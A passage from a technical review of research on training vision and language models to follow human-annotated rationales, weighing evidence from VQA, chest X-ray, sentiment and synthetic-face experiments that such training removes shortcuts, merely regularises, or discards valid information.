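| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Under the shift, the wrong regions helped about as much as the right ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Models trained on human regions and models trained on random ones were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

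Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. Every version did worse than UpDn on the questions it was trained on. HINT with human regions, for example, fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. The network seems to have partly forgotten which answers are common, which helps when the common answers change but otherwise lowers accuracy.

To test this explanation, they dropped the regions and added a term to the loss that pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. This term carries no information about where to look, yet applying it to 1% of the training data raised accuracy under the shift to 48.9%.

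The human regions did have some effect. HINT lost less accuracy on the unshifted data with human regions than with random ones, and its correct answers more often depended on a relevant region. But even then, only about 30% of its correct answers were most sensitive to one of the three most relevant regions, compared with about 20% for SCR.

The loss on unshifted data is a loss of knowledge, since knowing which answers are common is useful while they stay common. But it isn't a loss of knowledge that humans lack, because people also know that some answers are more common than others, and irrelevant regions caused a loss at least as large as human ones did.

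### A dispute about the questions

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments never tested the methods fairly. A network like UpDn gets its image regions from an object detector, which misses some objects and misnames others. Training a model to look at a cow can't help much if the detector has labeled the cow as something else.

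They measured the problem on GQA, a dataset whose questions come from detailed annotations of each picture. Only 30% of the training questions, and 26% to 27% of the test questions, came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Researchers also usually identify relevant objects by how much they overlap with the area a person marked. This method selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 when their content also had to match. If VQA-CPv2 has the same problem, many of the "human" regions in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues were irrelevant too, which would help explain why swapping them made so little difference.

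Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training inputs, matched the relevant objects by content, and tested on questions with complete inputs. Under a shift in answers, UpDn alone scored 62.5%. HINT raised this to 64.2%, SCR to 64.3%, and the newer method VisFIS to 68.8%. With uncorrected training inputs, HINT had slightly lowered accuracy on the same test questions.

The correction therefore matters, but it improves HINT and SCR by less than two points. It also brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose questions people wrote freely. VQA-HAT is closer than GQA to the data that Shrestha and colleagues used, so their finding about these two methods largely holds.

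Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether UpDn's answers depended on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying on those objects and only 14% while relying on them. Accuracy on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the relevant objects. This weakens the original claims for HINT and SCR, but it also weakens the case against them, because two models can reach the same score while relying on different parts of the image.

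A stricter test kept the question but changed the object in the input, so that the answer to a question about an animal might change from "cat" to "dog". UpDn scored 16.3% on this test, and 64.4% after training on inputs with the missing objects added. The improvement came from better training data rather than a penalty on explanations.

### When a plausible explanation goes with a correct answer

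VisFIS is the method of Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*. They designed it with the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues in mind. It adds four objectives to the ordinary loss:

- Sufficiency: the model should give the correct answer when it sees only the regions people marked as important.
- Uncertainty: it should spread its probability evenly over the answers when it sees only the unimportant regions.
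- Invariance: unimportant regions should receive no attribution.
- Alignment: the attributions over all regions should point in the same direction as the human scores, measured by cosine similarity.

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the human rationale to alter the training inputs. Invariance and alignment use it to judge the model's explanation.

On computer-generated scenes, VisFIS raised accuracy under a shift from 36.8% to 43.8% with exact masks, but lowered it to 33.3% with random masks. The pattern was the same on GQA and VQA-HAT, and human masks also helped a little without a shift. Regularisation can't explain these gains, because random masks should regularise about as much as human ones. In the same tests, the objectives of HINT and SCR did no better than training on image copies with random regions removed, which requires no human input.

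Ying and colleagues also tested the four objectives separately on the generated scenes. Alignment raised accuracy under the shift by 4.8 points and sufficiency by 4.1. Because alignment acts only on the explanation, these gains are evidence against the strongest form of the view that penalties only change appearances. However, the conditions were favourable, because the masks were exact and the model received whole objects rather than individual pixels.

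They then used 4 million predictions on these scenes to test when a plausible explanation goes with a correct answer. They measured each explanation's faithfulness by removing or keeping the regions it ranked highest and checking how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the most plausible ones came with correct answers about 90% of the time, and the least plausible about 12.5% of the time. Among the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

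The relationship may not be causal, since an easy question, for instance, might produce both a correct answer and a sensible explanation. But the relationship does show why average plausibility is a poor guide to a model's quality. Across models, plausibility and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14, with a margin of error that includes zero. The full VisFIS model was more accurate than the baseline, yet its explanations agreed less with the human scores.

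Direct tests of a model's reasons did not help predict its accuracy under a shift either. Ying and colleagues measured how well each model met the goals of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance on familiar data. Accuracy on familiar data alone correlated with accuracy under the shift at 0.86, and adding the three measures gave a correlation of 0.85.

### Chest X-rays with and without a shift

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) compares five ways of training a network to ignore what lies outside a mask on a chest X-ray. Two of them, the penalty of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the mask. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the network's raw scores for "sick" and "healthy", so it targets pixels that change that difference.

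Two more methods act on the network's internal features. ActDiff makes a copy of each X-ray in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order, then penalises the distance between the network's features for the copy and for the original:

loss = prediction loss + λ ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

Here o(x) stands for the features at a late layer. Tao and Shokri's later method works in much the same way. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart, and trains the first network to make that impossible. The fifth method, masked training, trains on the scrambled copies. All the tests used complete X-rays.

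One task was to detect an enlarged heart, with a circular mask that hid only the edges of the image. The other was to detect pneumonia, with boxes around the diseased regions. Viviano and colleagues made two versions of each task, one with a shift between training and test and one without. In the shifted version, a property of the X-ray that was associated with disease in training was associated with health in the test. For the heart task this property was the X-ray's source, and for pneumonia it was whether the beam entered the patient from the front or the back. The table gives the AUC.

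| Training | Heart, shift | Heart, no shift | Pneumonia, shift | Pneumonia, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The pneumonia network trained only on labels did far worse than guessing under the shift, because the shortcut now favored the wrong answer. Adding the gradient penalty barely changed this, and it did little harm to performance when there was no shift. For this task, the penalty seems to have removed little of the shortcut or of anything else the network had learned, as expected under this view.

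The methods that worked best against the shortcut lowered performance when there was no shift. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 under the shift but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 without one. Masked training lowered the AUC without a shift from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

These losses have several possible causes. A network trained only on X-rays with scrambled surroundings may fail on complete X-rays because they are unfamiliar, which could explain the masked training result. It can't explain the losses with ActDiff and the adversarial method, since both trained on complete X-rays. Those networks may have lost valid evidence outside the boxes, such as signs elsewhere in the chest, or the extra loss term may have made training harder. On the heart task without a shift, ActDiff's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs, which suggests that some runs failed.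 The experiment can't separate these causes. The size of the mask probably mattered too, since masked training lost only 0.03 on the heart task, where the mask left the heart and lungs visible.

Viviano and colleagues also measured how far the heat maps overlapped with the masks and found no reliable link between better overlap and better generalisation on X-rays. When ActDiff raised the pneumonia AUC to 0.68, one measure of overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask produced the best overlap on that task, but its AUC was still no better than guessing. On simple synthetic images, however, overlap and accuracy rose together.

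They suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by a particular part of the image. A network can learn a filter from pixels inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A confound can also lie inside the mask, where a penalty on the surroundings won't discourage the network from using it. Because their datasets were small and their distribution shifts extreme, they do not claim that good heat maps and good generalisation are unrelated in general.

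### Random words

The gains that Stacey and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues found for text raise the same question as the gains in VQA. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a comparison that earlier work had lacked. They trained two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, to pay attention either to the words people had highlighted in each text or to the same number of random words, drawn where possible from those not highlighted. The tasks were judging sentiment, hate speech and a writer's stance on a topic.

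Training a model to attend to random words often helped about as much as training it to attend to words that people had highlighted. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that BERT, trained only on the labels of 500 film reviews, had an F1 score of 0.74. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.) They also trained it with a penalty for the mismatch between its attention and the highlights, and tried five formulas for that mismatch. Depending on the formula, F1 was between 0.81 and 0.92 with human highlights and between 0.80 and 0.92 with random words.

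To test whether regularisation was responsible, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorising. Ordinary BERT began to memorise after about 100 training steps, but BERT with attention training did not. Its loss curves looked much alike whether attention was trained on human-chosen or random words.

The explanations also showed no sign of a deeper change. SHAP estimates each word's influence by removing words in many combinations, and its estimates did not agree more with the human highlights when the model's attention did. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz had reported a similar result in 2025 for other kinds of explanation.

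The human highlights did matter when a strong shortcut was present. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in some training reviews, putting exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. When they did this to 75% of the training reviews, BERT trained on labels alone had an F1 of 0.55 on unaltered reviews. With human highlights it scored between 0.64 and 0.83, and with random words between 0.43 and 0.77. Human highlights did better than random words under four of the five formulas.

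Even so, BERT kept relying on the shortcut. On reviews with the punctuation reversed, its F1 was at most 0.01 whichever words it had trained on. It seems to have learned more about the words from the highlights, which helped when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. DeBERTa did somewhat better on reversed punctuation. Its F1 was 0.05 after training on labels alone. Under the most effective formula for this test, it was 0.31 with random words and 0.45 with human highlights, and under the next best formula, 0.20 and 0.37.

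The benefits also vary with the model and the task. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four language models with human highlights on six datasets. BERT improved on topics not in its training data, but they found no consistent pattern across models and tasks.

Outside text, a robotics experiment suggests that the human data itself can improve performance. In *GazeAct* (2026), robots learned from people who operated them remotely while a device recorded where they looked. Robots whose attention was trained on this gaze succeeded more often on every task than robots trained to attend to the centre of the image, to the whole image evenly, or to the regions that a standard program predicted people would look at. Gaze may be unusually informative here because people were looking at what they were about to handle.

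### Three shortcuts and four objectives

A random control can show that human rationales contribute something, but not whether the model now relies on the right evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this directly on their pictures of clothes by comparing the model's accuracy when given only the garment with its accuracy when given only the shortcut.

They used three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a tint over the whole image, and the subject of the background photograph, so that one type of garment might appear mostly in front of ships. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, depending on the training set. In the test images used to measure robustness, it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten types of garment.

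They trained networks with each of the four VisFIS objectives separately and with all four together. Here, sufficiency means training on extra copies of the images that show the garment on a plain background, and uncertainty means training on copies with the garment covered. Invariance penalises the share of the gradient that falls outside the garment, and alignment rewards a gradient map that resembles the garment's outline.

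On the robustness test, sufficiency brought average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points, while invariance and alignment brought at most 1.6. For plausibility, invariance and alignment helped more than sufficiency, raising the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average. Uncertainty rarely improved robustness or plausibility.

The results of the reliance tests matched the accuracy figures. After training with sufficiency, networks generally did better on the garment alone and depended less on the shortcut. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

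These differences depended on the kind of shortcut. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the garment, because a cut-out copy of the garment contains neither. A tint also covers the garment, so the tint remains in the copy. Against tints, sufficiency lost most of its advantage, and the two objectives that act on explanations became more competitive.

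The form of the invariance objective suggests one way an explanation can improve without the model losing anything. Suppose half of the total gradient lies on the background. If training triples the gradient on the garment and leaves the background's gradient unchanged, the background's share falls from 50% to 25%. The penalty halves, but the model responds to a small change in the background exactly as before. The original penalty of Ross and colleagues can't be reduced this way, because it adds up the gradients themselves and not their shares.

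The training used simple gradients, and the gains in plausibility carried over to two related gradient-based methods. They carried over less well to three methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the networks had come to rely on the garment as much as the gradient maps suggested, all six methods should have shown it.

In one case, where the coloured square matched 95% of garments in training, the combined objective improved accuracy on the robustness test, made the network rely more on the garment and less on the square, and moved the heat maps towards the garment. But the heat maps became less faithful. When Dembinsky and colleagues altered pixels in the order the maps ranked them, the network's predictions followed that order less closely than before. They conclude that the explanation had moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour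 had.

Proponents of this view connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Agreement with a human rationale may be useful evidence about an ordinary model, but it is weaker evidence about a model that was rewarded in training for that agreement.

For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues reported the penalty strength λ that did best on the robustness test, so poor tuning within their range doesn't explain these weak results. But the range stopped at λ = 1, where the invariance term was often much smaller than the prediction loss, and Ross and colleagues had recommended making the two roughly equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small values of λ shifted the explanations and that the effect then levelled off, but a stronger penalty might still have changed behaviour more.

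Another experiment shows that altering the data is not always better than penalising the explanation. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) uses human saliency maps, which record the parts of an image people find important, either in the loss or to blur the rest of each training image. Using them in the loss gave much better accuracy. This may be because blurring degrades the training images, whereas the sufficiency objective keeps the originals and adds cut-out copies.

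Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject rationale supervision. They cite work on detecting cracks in metal, where the target explanation is the stress field around the crack's tip, as given by physics. Even a penalty on attributions can be useful in such cases, because the target reflects what causes the outcome and not merely what an annotator finds convincing.

### What remains of the case for human reasons

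The gradient penalty restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 55% to 96% on images where the shortcut no longer works. A better-looking explanation alone couldn't do that, so the network must have come to rely on the digits. Regularisation is unlikely to explain such a complete recovery, because the masks marked the one feature that had caused the failure. Ghitu and colleagues' gains on skin and plant images are also changes in behaviour, and their penalty covers larger changes to the input than a simple gradient does. A control with random masks would make those results more convincing.

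The claim that human reasons can remove shortcuts therefore still holds for strong shortcuts that people can identify and mark, particularly when the method limits the effect of large changes or removes the shortcut from some of the training inputs. It has much less support where there is no obvious shortcut. For example, higher accuracy on new text datasets doesn't show that a model has adopted the annotators' reasons unless random highlights fail to produce the same gain. A heat map's shift to the right place is even weaker evidence if training rewarded that shift.

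The risk of suppressing knowledge that humans lack therefore depends on the method. If a penalty changes little besides the explanation, the model will probably keep using a valid feature that humans don't recognise, along with the shortcuts. Sufficiency training changes behaviour more, but its cut-out copies omit everything outside the rationale, so it discourages the model from using a valid feature there, just as it discourages it from using a coloured square. Dembinsky and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because the garment was the only valid evidence in their images. The pneumonia X-rays may have contained valid evidence outside the boxes, and on those images the methods most effective against the shortcut also lost the most accuracy when there was no shift.

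## The view that human reasons exclude valid information

The pneumonia networks that became less accurate when the data had not shifted may have lost valid evidence, but nobody knows what evidence those X-rays contained outside the boxes. An invented example avoids this problem because every quantity in it is known.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a model must predict Y = C + U, where C is a known valid feature and U is a second cause that nobody has recognised. C and U are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives C exactly, but it receives U only through two noisy readings:

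V = U + noise of variance 1

S = U + noise of variance 0.25

V is an unrecognised feature that is valid because its link to U holds everywhere. It could be a faint lung texture that a disease causes. S is a shortcut, such as a trace of the equipment that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. After a distribution shift, S varies as much as before but is unrelated to U. In the training data, S looks like the better evidence because its correlation with Y is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for V.

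With plenty of data and no guidance, a linear model uses all three features. It gives C a weight of 1 and estimates U from V and S, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The precisions are 1 for V, 4 for S and 1 for what the model knows about U in advance, so they add up to 6. The estimate of U is V/6 + 4S/6, and its expected squared error is 1/6, or 0.17. After the shift, the error is the variance of U − V/6 − 2S/3:

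(5/6)² + (1/6)² + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 1.28

A model restricted to C misses U altogether, so its error is 1 before and after the shift. If a person forbids only S, the model estimates U as V/2, and its error is 0.5 before and after the shift.

| Training | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Only C allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Only S forbidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |
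| Equal penalty on V and S | 0.37 | 0.77 |

After the shift, the model restricted to human reasons has a lower error than the model with no guidance, but twice the error it would have if it could also use V. Averaged over all cases, the restricted model does better than the one with no guidance only if more than three quarters of the cases come after the shift.

The last row of the table replaces the ban with a soft penalty, λ(v² + s²), where v and s are the weights on V and S. It uses λ = 2, which is close to the value that minimizes error after the shift. No value of λ brings that error below 0.77, because the penalty applies equally to V and S.

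The example assumes unlimited training data. With few labeled examples, a restriction has a further benefit, which Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, describe with an upper bound on a model's error. Roughly, the error is at most the sum of three terms:

- the error of the best model that satisfies the human explanation
- twice the complexity of the set of models that satisfy it, meaning how well such models can fit random labels
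- a term that shrinks as the number of labeled examples grows.

A stricter explanation leaves fewer models to choose from, which lowers complexity but can raise the error of the best remaining model. Pukdee and colleagues note that even the best classifier may violate the human explanation, and that too tight a constraint can leave no good classifier. For linear models with many features, keeping the weights within 30 degrees of a given direction roughly halves their bound on complexity, about as much as quadrupling the number of labels would. More labels also lower the complexity term, so the restriction helps less as data accumulate. But they don't lower the error of the best permitted model, so any error caused by excluding valid evidence remains.

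### Penalising whatever people have not named

Hong and colleagues analyse a similar case, also using a linear model but with several features of each kind. They penalise the weights on unknown concepts U and shortcuts S alike, but not the weights on known concepts C.

These penalties apply to weights rather than attributions. The difference hardly matters in a linear model, where a feature's weight is also its input gradient. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, therefore has the same effect in that model as a gradient penalty on everything outside the human rationale. In a deep network, weights and gradients can differ greatly, so the analysis applies to explanation penalties only by analogy.

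Under an L2 penalty of strength λ, the weights on U and S are

(A + λI)⁻¹ b

where A contains the variances and covariances of these features and b contains their covariances with Y, after removing whatever C can predict. The term λI adds the same amount to every feature's variance, whether the feature is valid or not. As λ grows, all the weights approach zero. (The last row of the table above comes from this formula.)

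Hong and colleagues also state that an L2 penalty can never increase the size of the weight on a shortcut, but in their own simulations the penalty made a model more dependent on a shortcut. Their proof covers certain combinations of features, and a single weight can grow while all of those combinations shrink. In the worked example, a penalty with λ = 1 cuts the weight on S from 0.67 to 0.35 but raises the weight on V from 0.17 to 0.22, so the penalty would have made the model rely more on the shortcut if the shortcut had been V.

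The simulations used the rule Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ with three different shortcuts. Each shortcut was random in the test data.

When the shortcut was a mixture of C₁ and C₂, every penalty worked, because the model could get the same information from the known concepts without being penalized.

When the shortcut was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, the L2 and L1 penalties both failed. L1, which adds up the absolute weights, moved all the weight to the shortcut because that made the penalty smaller. With the features on a common scale, the correct weights on U₁ and U₂ add 1 + 2 = 3 to the penalty, while replacing both with the shortcut adds only about 2.3. Both penalties also failed when the shortcut was Y plus noise.

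One method, which penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the outcome, succeeded with all three shortcuts. But Hong and colleagues set those effects by hand, to study the penalty separately from errors in estimating them. They used 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which made the penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times as heavy. In practice, setting the effects this way amounts to negative annotation by someone who already knows the shortcut.

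In another series, they varied the correlation between S and U in the training data. The table gives the squared error on test data.

| Correlation of S with U | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Shortcut identified by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
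| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

At correlations of 0.15 and above, the L2 penalty gave worse results than no penalty. A combined penalty called EYE did worse than L2 at every correlation level. Training error was almost zero throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

The analysis suggests why L1 did well here. If S = δ₁C + δ₂U, each unit of weight on S replaces δ₁ units on C and δ₂ units on U. An L1 penalty on all three features removes S if δ₁ + δ₂ is less than 1, because weight on S then adds more to the penalty than it removes. Whether the penalty removes the right feature therefore depends on δ₁ and δ₂, and it would also remove a valid feature with the same values.

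The penalties also lost their effect in a small neural network, even when the shortcut depended only on known concepts. Later layers can make up for small weights in the first layer.

On real data, the outcome depended on the task. Hong and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in training and contradicted it in the test. Penalties over a wide range of strengths removed this shortcut without hurting accuracy, probably because the known concepts were enough to recognise the digits. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they selected examples so that negation words signalled a contradiction in training but not in the test. Penalties above a strength of 0.01 reduced reliance on negation but also lowered performance. These penalties pushed the weights on unknown concepts towards zero, while the weights on the shortcut still varied. A third task, predicting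 how long patients stay in intensive care, used ten artificial shortcuts so closely tied to the outcome that they were hard to remove with penalties.

The "unknown" concepts in these datasets are poor proxies for knowledge that people lack. In the intensive care data, they were the seven variables least correlated with length of stay, and doctors may understand all of them. In the digit data, they came from a network trained on ordinary photographs. That network can detect colour, so the concepts may have included the shortcut itself. The experiments show that an indiscriminate penalty weakens unannotated features, but nobody confirmed that the features it weakened on real data were valid.

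### Loose and binding penalties on a language model

A deep network may be able to satisfy an explanation penalty without giving up any information. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested when this happens. They trained a language model to judge sentiment, using 6,920 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film review excerpts, and tested it on other SST sentences and on longer reviews from four other sources.

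Their penalties compared the human rationale with one of three attributions. The simplest was the attention in the top layer. The second, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each word contributes to the output. The third, input-times-gradient, multiplies the numbers that represent a word by their gradients, which also depend on the whole network.

They applied each penalty in two ways. The loose version is the usual sum of prediction loss and λ times explanation loss, with λ chosen to give the best predictions. The binding version minimises the prediction loss subject to a limit on the explanation loss:

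minimise prediction loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss the model could reach when trained on that loss alone. The model then can't improve its predictions by making its explanations worse.

To test whether the model's internal processing had changed, Ferreira and colleagues used attribution methods that were not used in training. One method, DecompX, tracks each word's contribution through every layer. The researchers scored plausibility as the percentage chance that a word in the rationale gets a higher attribution than a word outside it, so random attributions would score about 50. The other columns give F1, averaged over 15 runs.

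| Training | Plausibility (DecompX) | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Loose, attention | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Binding, attention | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Binding, rollout | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Binding, input-times-gradient | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

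The loose penalty on attention raised the plausibility of the top layer's attention from 35.6 to 78.6, but the DecompX score barely moved. The model had redirected its attention in the top layer and left the lower layers mostly unchanged. This is possible because, by the top layer, the numbers at each word's position already mix information from the whole sentence. Attention to a highlighted word can therefore pass on evidence from words that nobody highlighted, even under the binding version of the penalty.

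The loose penalties on rollout and input-times-gradient had little effect on anything. Rollout's own plausibility rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, because most of the explanation loss remained after training. When Ferreira and colleagues raised λ, the explanation loss fell but the prediction loss rose, more steeply for rollout than for attention.

Binding penalties on these two attributions did change the model, and both lowered F1 on all five test sets. The rollout penalty raised the DecompX score from 57.5 to 81.3 and lowered F1 on SST from 94.4 to 91.1. The input-times-gradient penalty lowered F1 on the Movies reviews from 91.0 to 75.8.

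Ferreira and colleagues inferred the change in reliance from attributions and did not test it by deleting words from the retrained models. They did test DecompX on the ordinary model, by keeping or removing the words it ranked highest, and found it among the most faithful of their methods. The changes also appeared under several methods, which would be unlikely if only the explanations had changed and not what the models relied on.

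These results fit both sceptical views of rationale supervision, under different conditions. A penalty on one layer's attention mostly changes the explanation. A binding penalty on the whole network changes the evidence the model uses and lowers accuracy. Unlike in the worked example, the restriction didn't help on unfamiliar data either. SST had no strong planted shortcut, so the penalty had less to remove.

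### Whether the rationales contain enough information

Sentiment is a poor task for showing that the restricted models lost accuracy because they lost knowledge that humans lack. The labels in SST come from people's own ratings, so they depend on evidence that people respond to when they read. A model may find statistical cues that readers don't notice, but a loss of three points is not evidence of superhuman skill at judging what humans feel. The rationales may instead have left out evidence that everyone understands.

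The SST rationales make this likely, because a program derived them from sentiment ratings and nobody highlighted the words. According to Kamp and colleagues, people rated whole sentences and the phrases inside them. Working down from the full sentence, the program marks a phrase if its rating is higher than the ratings of all its parts. The marked phrases cover about 46% of the words, but they are a guess about which words would justify the label.

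Even rationales that people choose can be incomplete. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave the language model BERT only the words in the human rationale. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, where the model judges answers to questions about a passage. It fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.4%, on FEVER, where the model checks claims against Wikipedia. It fell from 89.7% to 73.9% on E-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

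Accuracy could have fallen partly because the shortened texts were unfamiliar to the model, so Carton and colleagues also trained BERT on both full and shortened versions. Accuracy on E-SNLI rationales then became almost perfect, but annotators had followed different rules for different labels, so the pattern of highlighting may have revealed the answer. On MultiRC, the model still got more than 20% of the answers wrong.

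The overall gain on MultiRC includes losses on individual questions. Before the extra training, BERT answered 26% of the questions wrongly from the rationale alone, but it could answer 27% of those correctly from the full text. Deleting the unmarked words therefore turned about 7% of all answers from right to wrong, while it corrected about 13%.

In one example, a girl called Mandy likes making pictures of flowers, and the question is whether she likes making pictures of baseball. The annotator's rationale omitted the words about flowers. Two models answered correctly from text they had selected themselves, but incorrectly from the human rationale. The omitted words are a known valid feature, because any reader would see that they matter.

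Leaving relevant words out of a rationale also does more damage than including irrelevant ones. The MultiRC rationales lost their advantage over the full text once Carton and colleagues had removed about 40% of their words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. Their best models labeled words as important or unimportant and left all of them visible. On MultiRC, the best model reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a model that hid the words it predicted people wouldn't mark, though the two models also differed in other ways. Ignoring the insufficient rationales during training didn't help, perhaps because it left too little data.

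These were reading comprehension tasks. Carton and colleagues expect sentiment rationales to contain more redundant evidence, so a sentiment rationale may omit more evidence than a MultiRC rationale and still be sufficient.

Researchers often measure whether a rationale contains enough information with a score called sufficiency:

sufficiency = probability of the correct label given the full text − probability given the rationale alone

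A score of zero means the model is as confident when given only the rationale as when given the whole text. Kamp and colleagues found no reliable evidence that rationales with lower scores are more useful for training. Across six datasets, the correlation between a dataset's average score and BERT's improvement from attention training was −0.49, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the score mainly reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction.

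They also found that models were more often right on examples with high scores. This is partly arithmetic, because a score above 0.5 requires the model to give a probability above 0.5 to the correct label on the full text, so with two labels its answer must be correct.

A comparison on HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech with several annotators per text, gives better evidence about what annotators leave out. Kamp and colleagues trained models with rationales containing either every word that any annotator had highlighted or only the words that all of them had. The broader rationales worked better for three of the four models and equally well for the fourth. With ModernBERT, for example, they raised F1 by 22% over ordinary training, compared with 14% for the narrower ones. The words annotators mark also depend on their instructions, and *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for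 a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that specific instructions may lower a model's classification performance.

The other ordinary explanation for the losses in sentiment classification is that the penalty made the models harder to train. With the binding penalty on input-times-gradient, F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15.1 points across runs, compared with 4.4 for training on labels alone. If the penalty had only removed useful evidence, F1 should have fallen by more similar amounts across runs.

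The losses under this penalty also grew with the length of the texts. F1 fell by 2.8 points on SST, where texts average about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), 3.9 on Amazon (107 tokens), 5.4 on Yelp (168), 7.9 on IMDB (288) and 15.2 on Movies (786). What a model learns from short sentences may transfer badly to long reviews. Under rollout, however, the losses were between 1.5 and 3.3 points and were largest on the shortest texts, so length can't explain them. Incomplete rationales remain a plausible explanation for those losses.

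### The missing experiment

A direct test of this view would apply an explanation penalty to a task with a feature that people do not recognise as valid but that researchers have independently confirmed to be so. None of the experiments described so far does this, and a brief literature search found no other that does. Ross and colleagues' experiment with coloured images comes close in one respect, because the penalty stopped the model from using a rule that still worked on the test data. But people could see that rule, and the model had another that worked equally well.

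The closest experiment on a task that people find hard suggests the opposite of this view. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell real faces from synthetic ones. They showed 363 people 1,000 pairs of faces, each with one real and one synthetic face, and asked them to tell which was which and mark the regions that supported their choice. Participants were right 69.2% of the time, whereas people in an earlier version without marking did no better than guessing.

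Boyd and colleagues kept only the marks from correct answers, which gave them 1,821 training images. Their loss gave equal weight to the prediction loss and the squared difference between the human map and the network's heat map. They tested the networks on 600,000 synthetic faces from six generators, five of which had supplied no training images. The added term improved accuracy for all four network designs. Networks trained on labels alone did not match this accuracy even with seven times as many images, and neither did networks trained with outlines of the parts of the face in place of the human maps. A follow-up, *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, reports that ordinary training on chest X-rays needed 6.1 times as much data to match networks guided by people.

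Rationales from people who are barely competent at a task can still improve a model, which counts against the claim that human guidance holds models back wherever humans are weak. But this doesn't show that the networks kept all their valid evidence. The penalty only controls which region a network relies on, so the network could still use a pixel pattern inside the marked region that no person can see. Testing mainly on new generators also favours any method that removes traces specific to the old ones.

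Synthetic faces could still support the missing experiment. Boyd and colleagues cite research reporting that images from many generator designs have artefacts in their frequency spectra. Such an artefact would count as an unrecognised valid feature if it identified synthetic faces from new generators and people could not perceive it. Researchers would have to confirm both conditions without using the network they planned to train. They would also need a known shortcut in the same images.

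They could then compare five kinds of training:

- labels alone
- a penalty on the shortcut only
- a binding penalty on everything outside the human rationale
- the same penalty, with the rationale extended to include the unrecognised feature
- the same penalty with random rationales of equal size.

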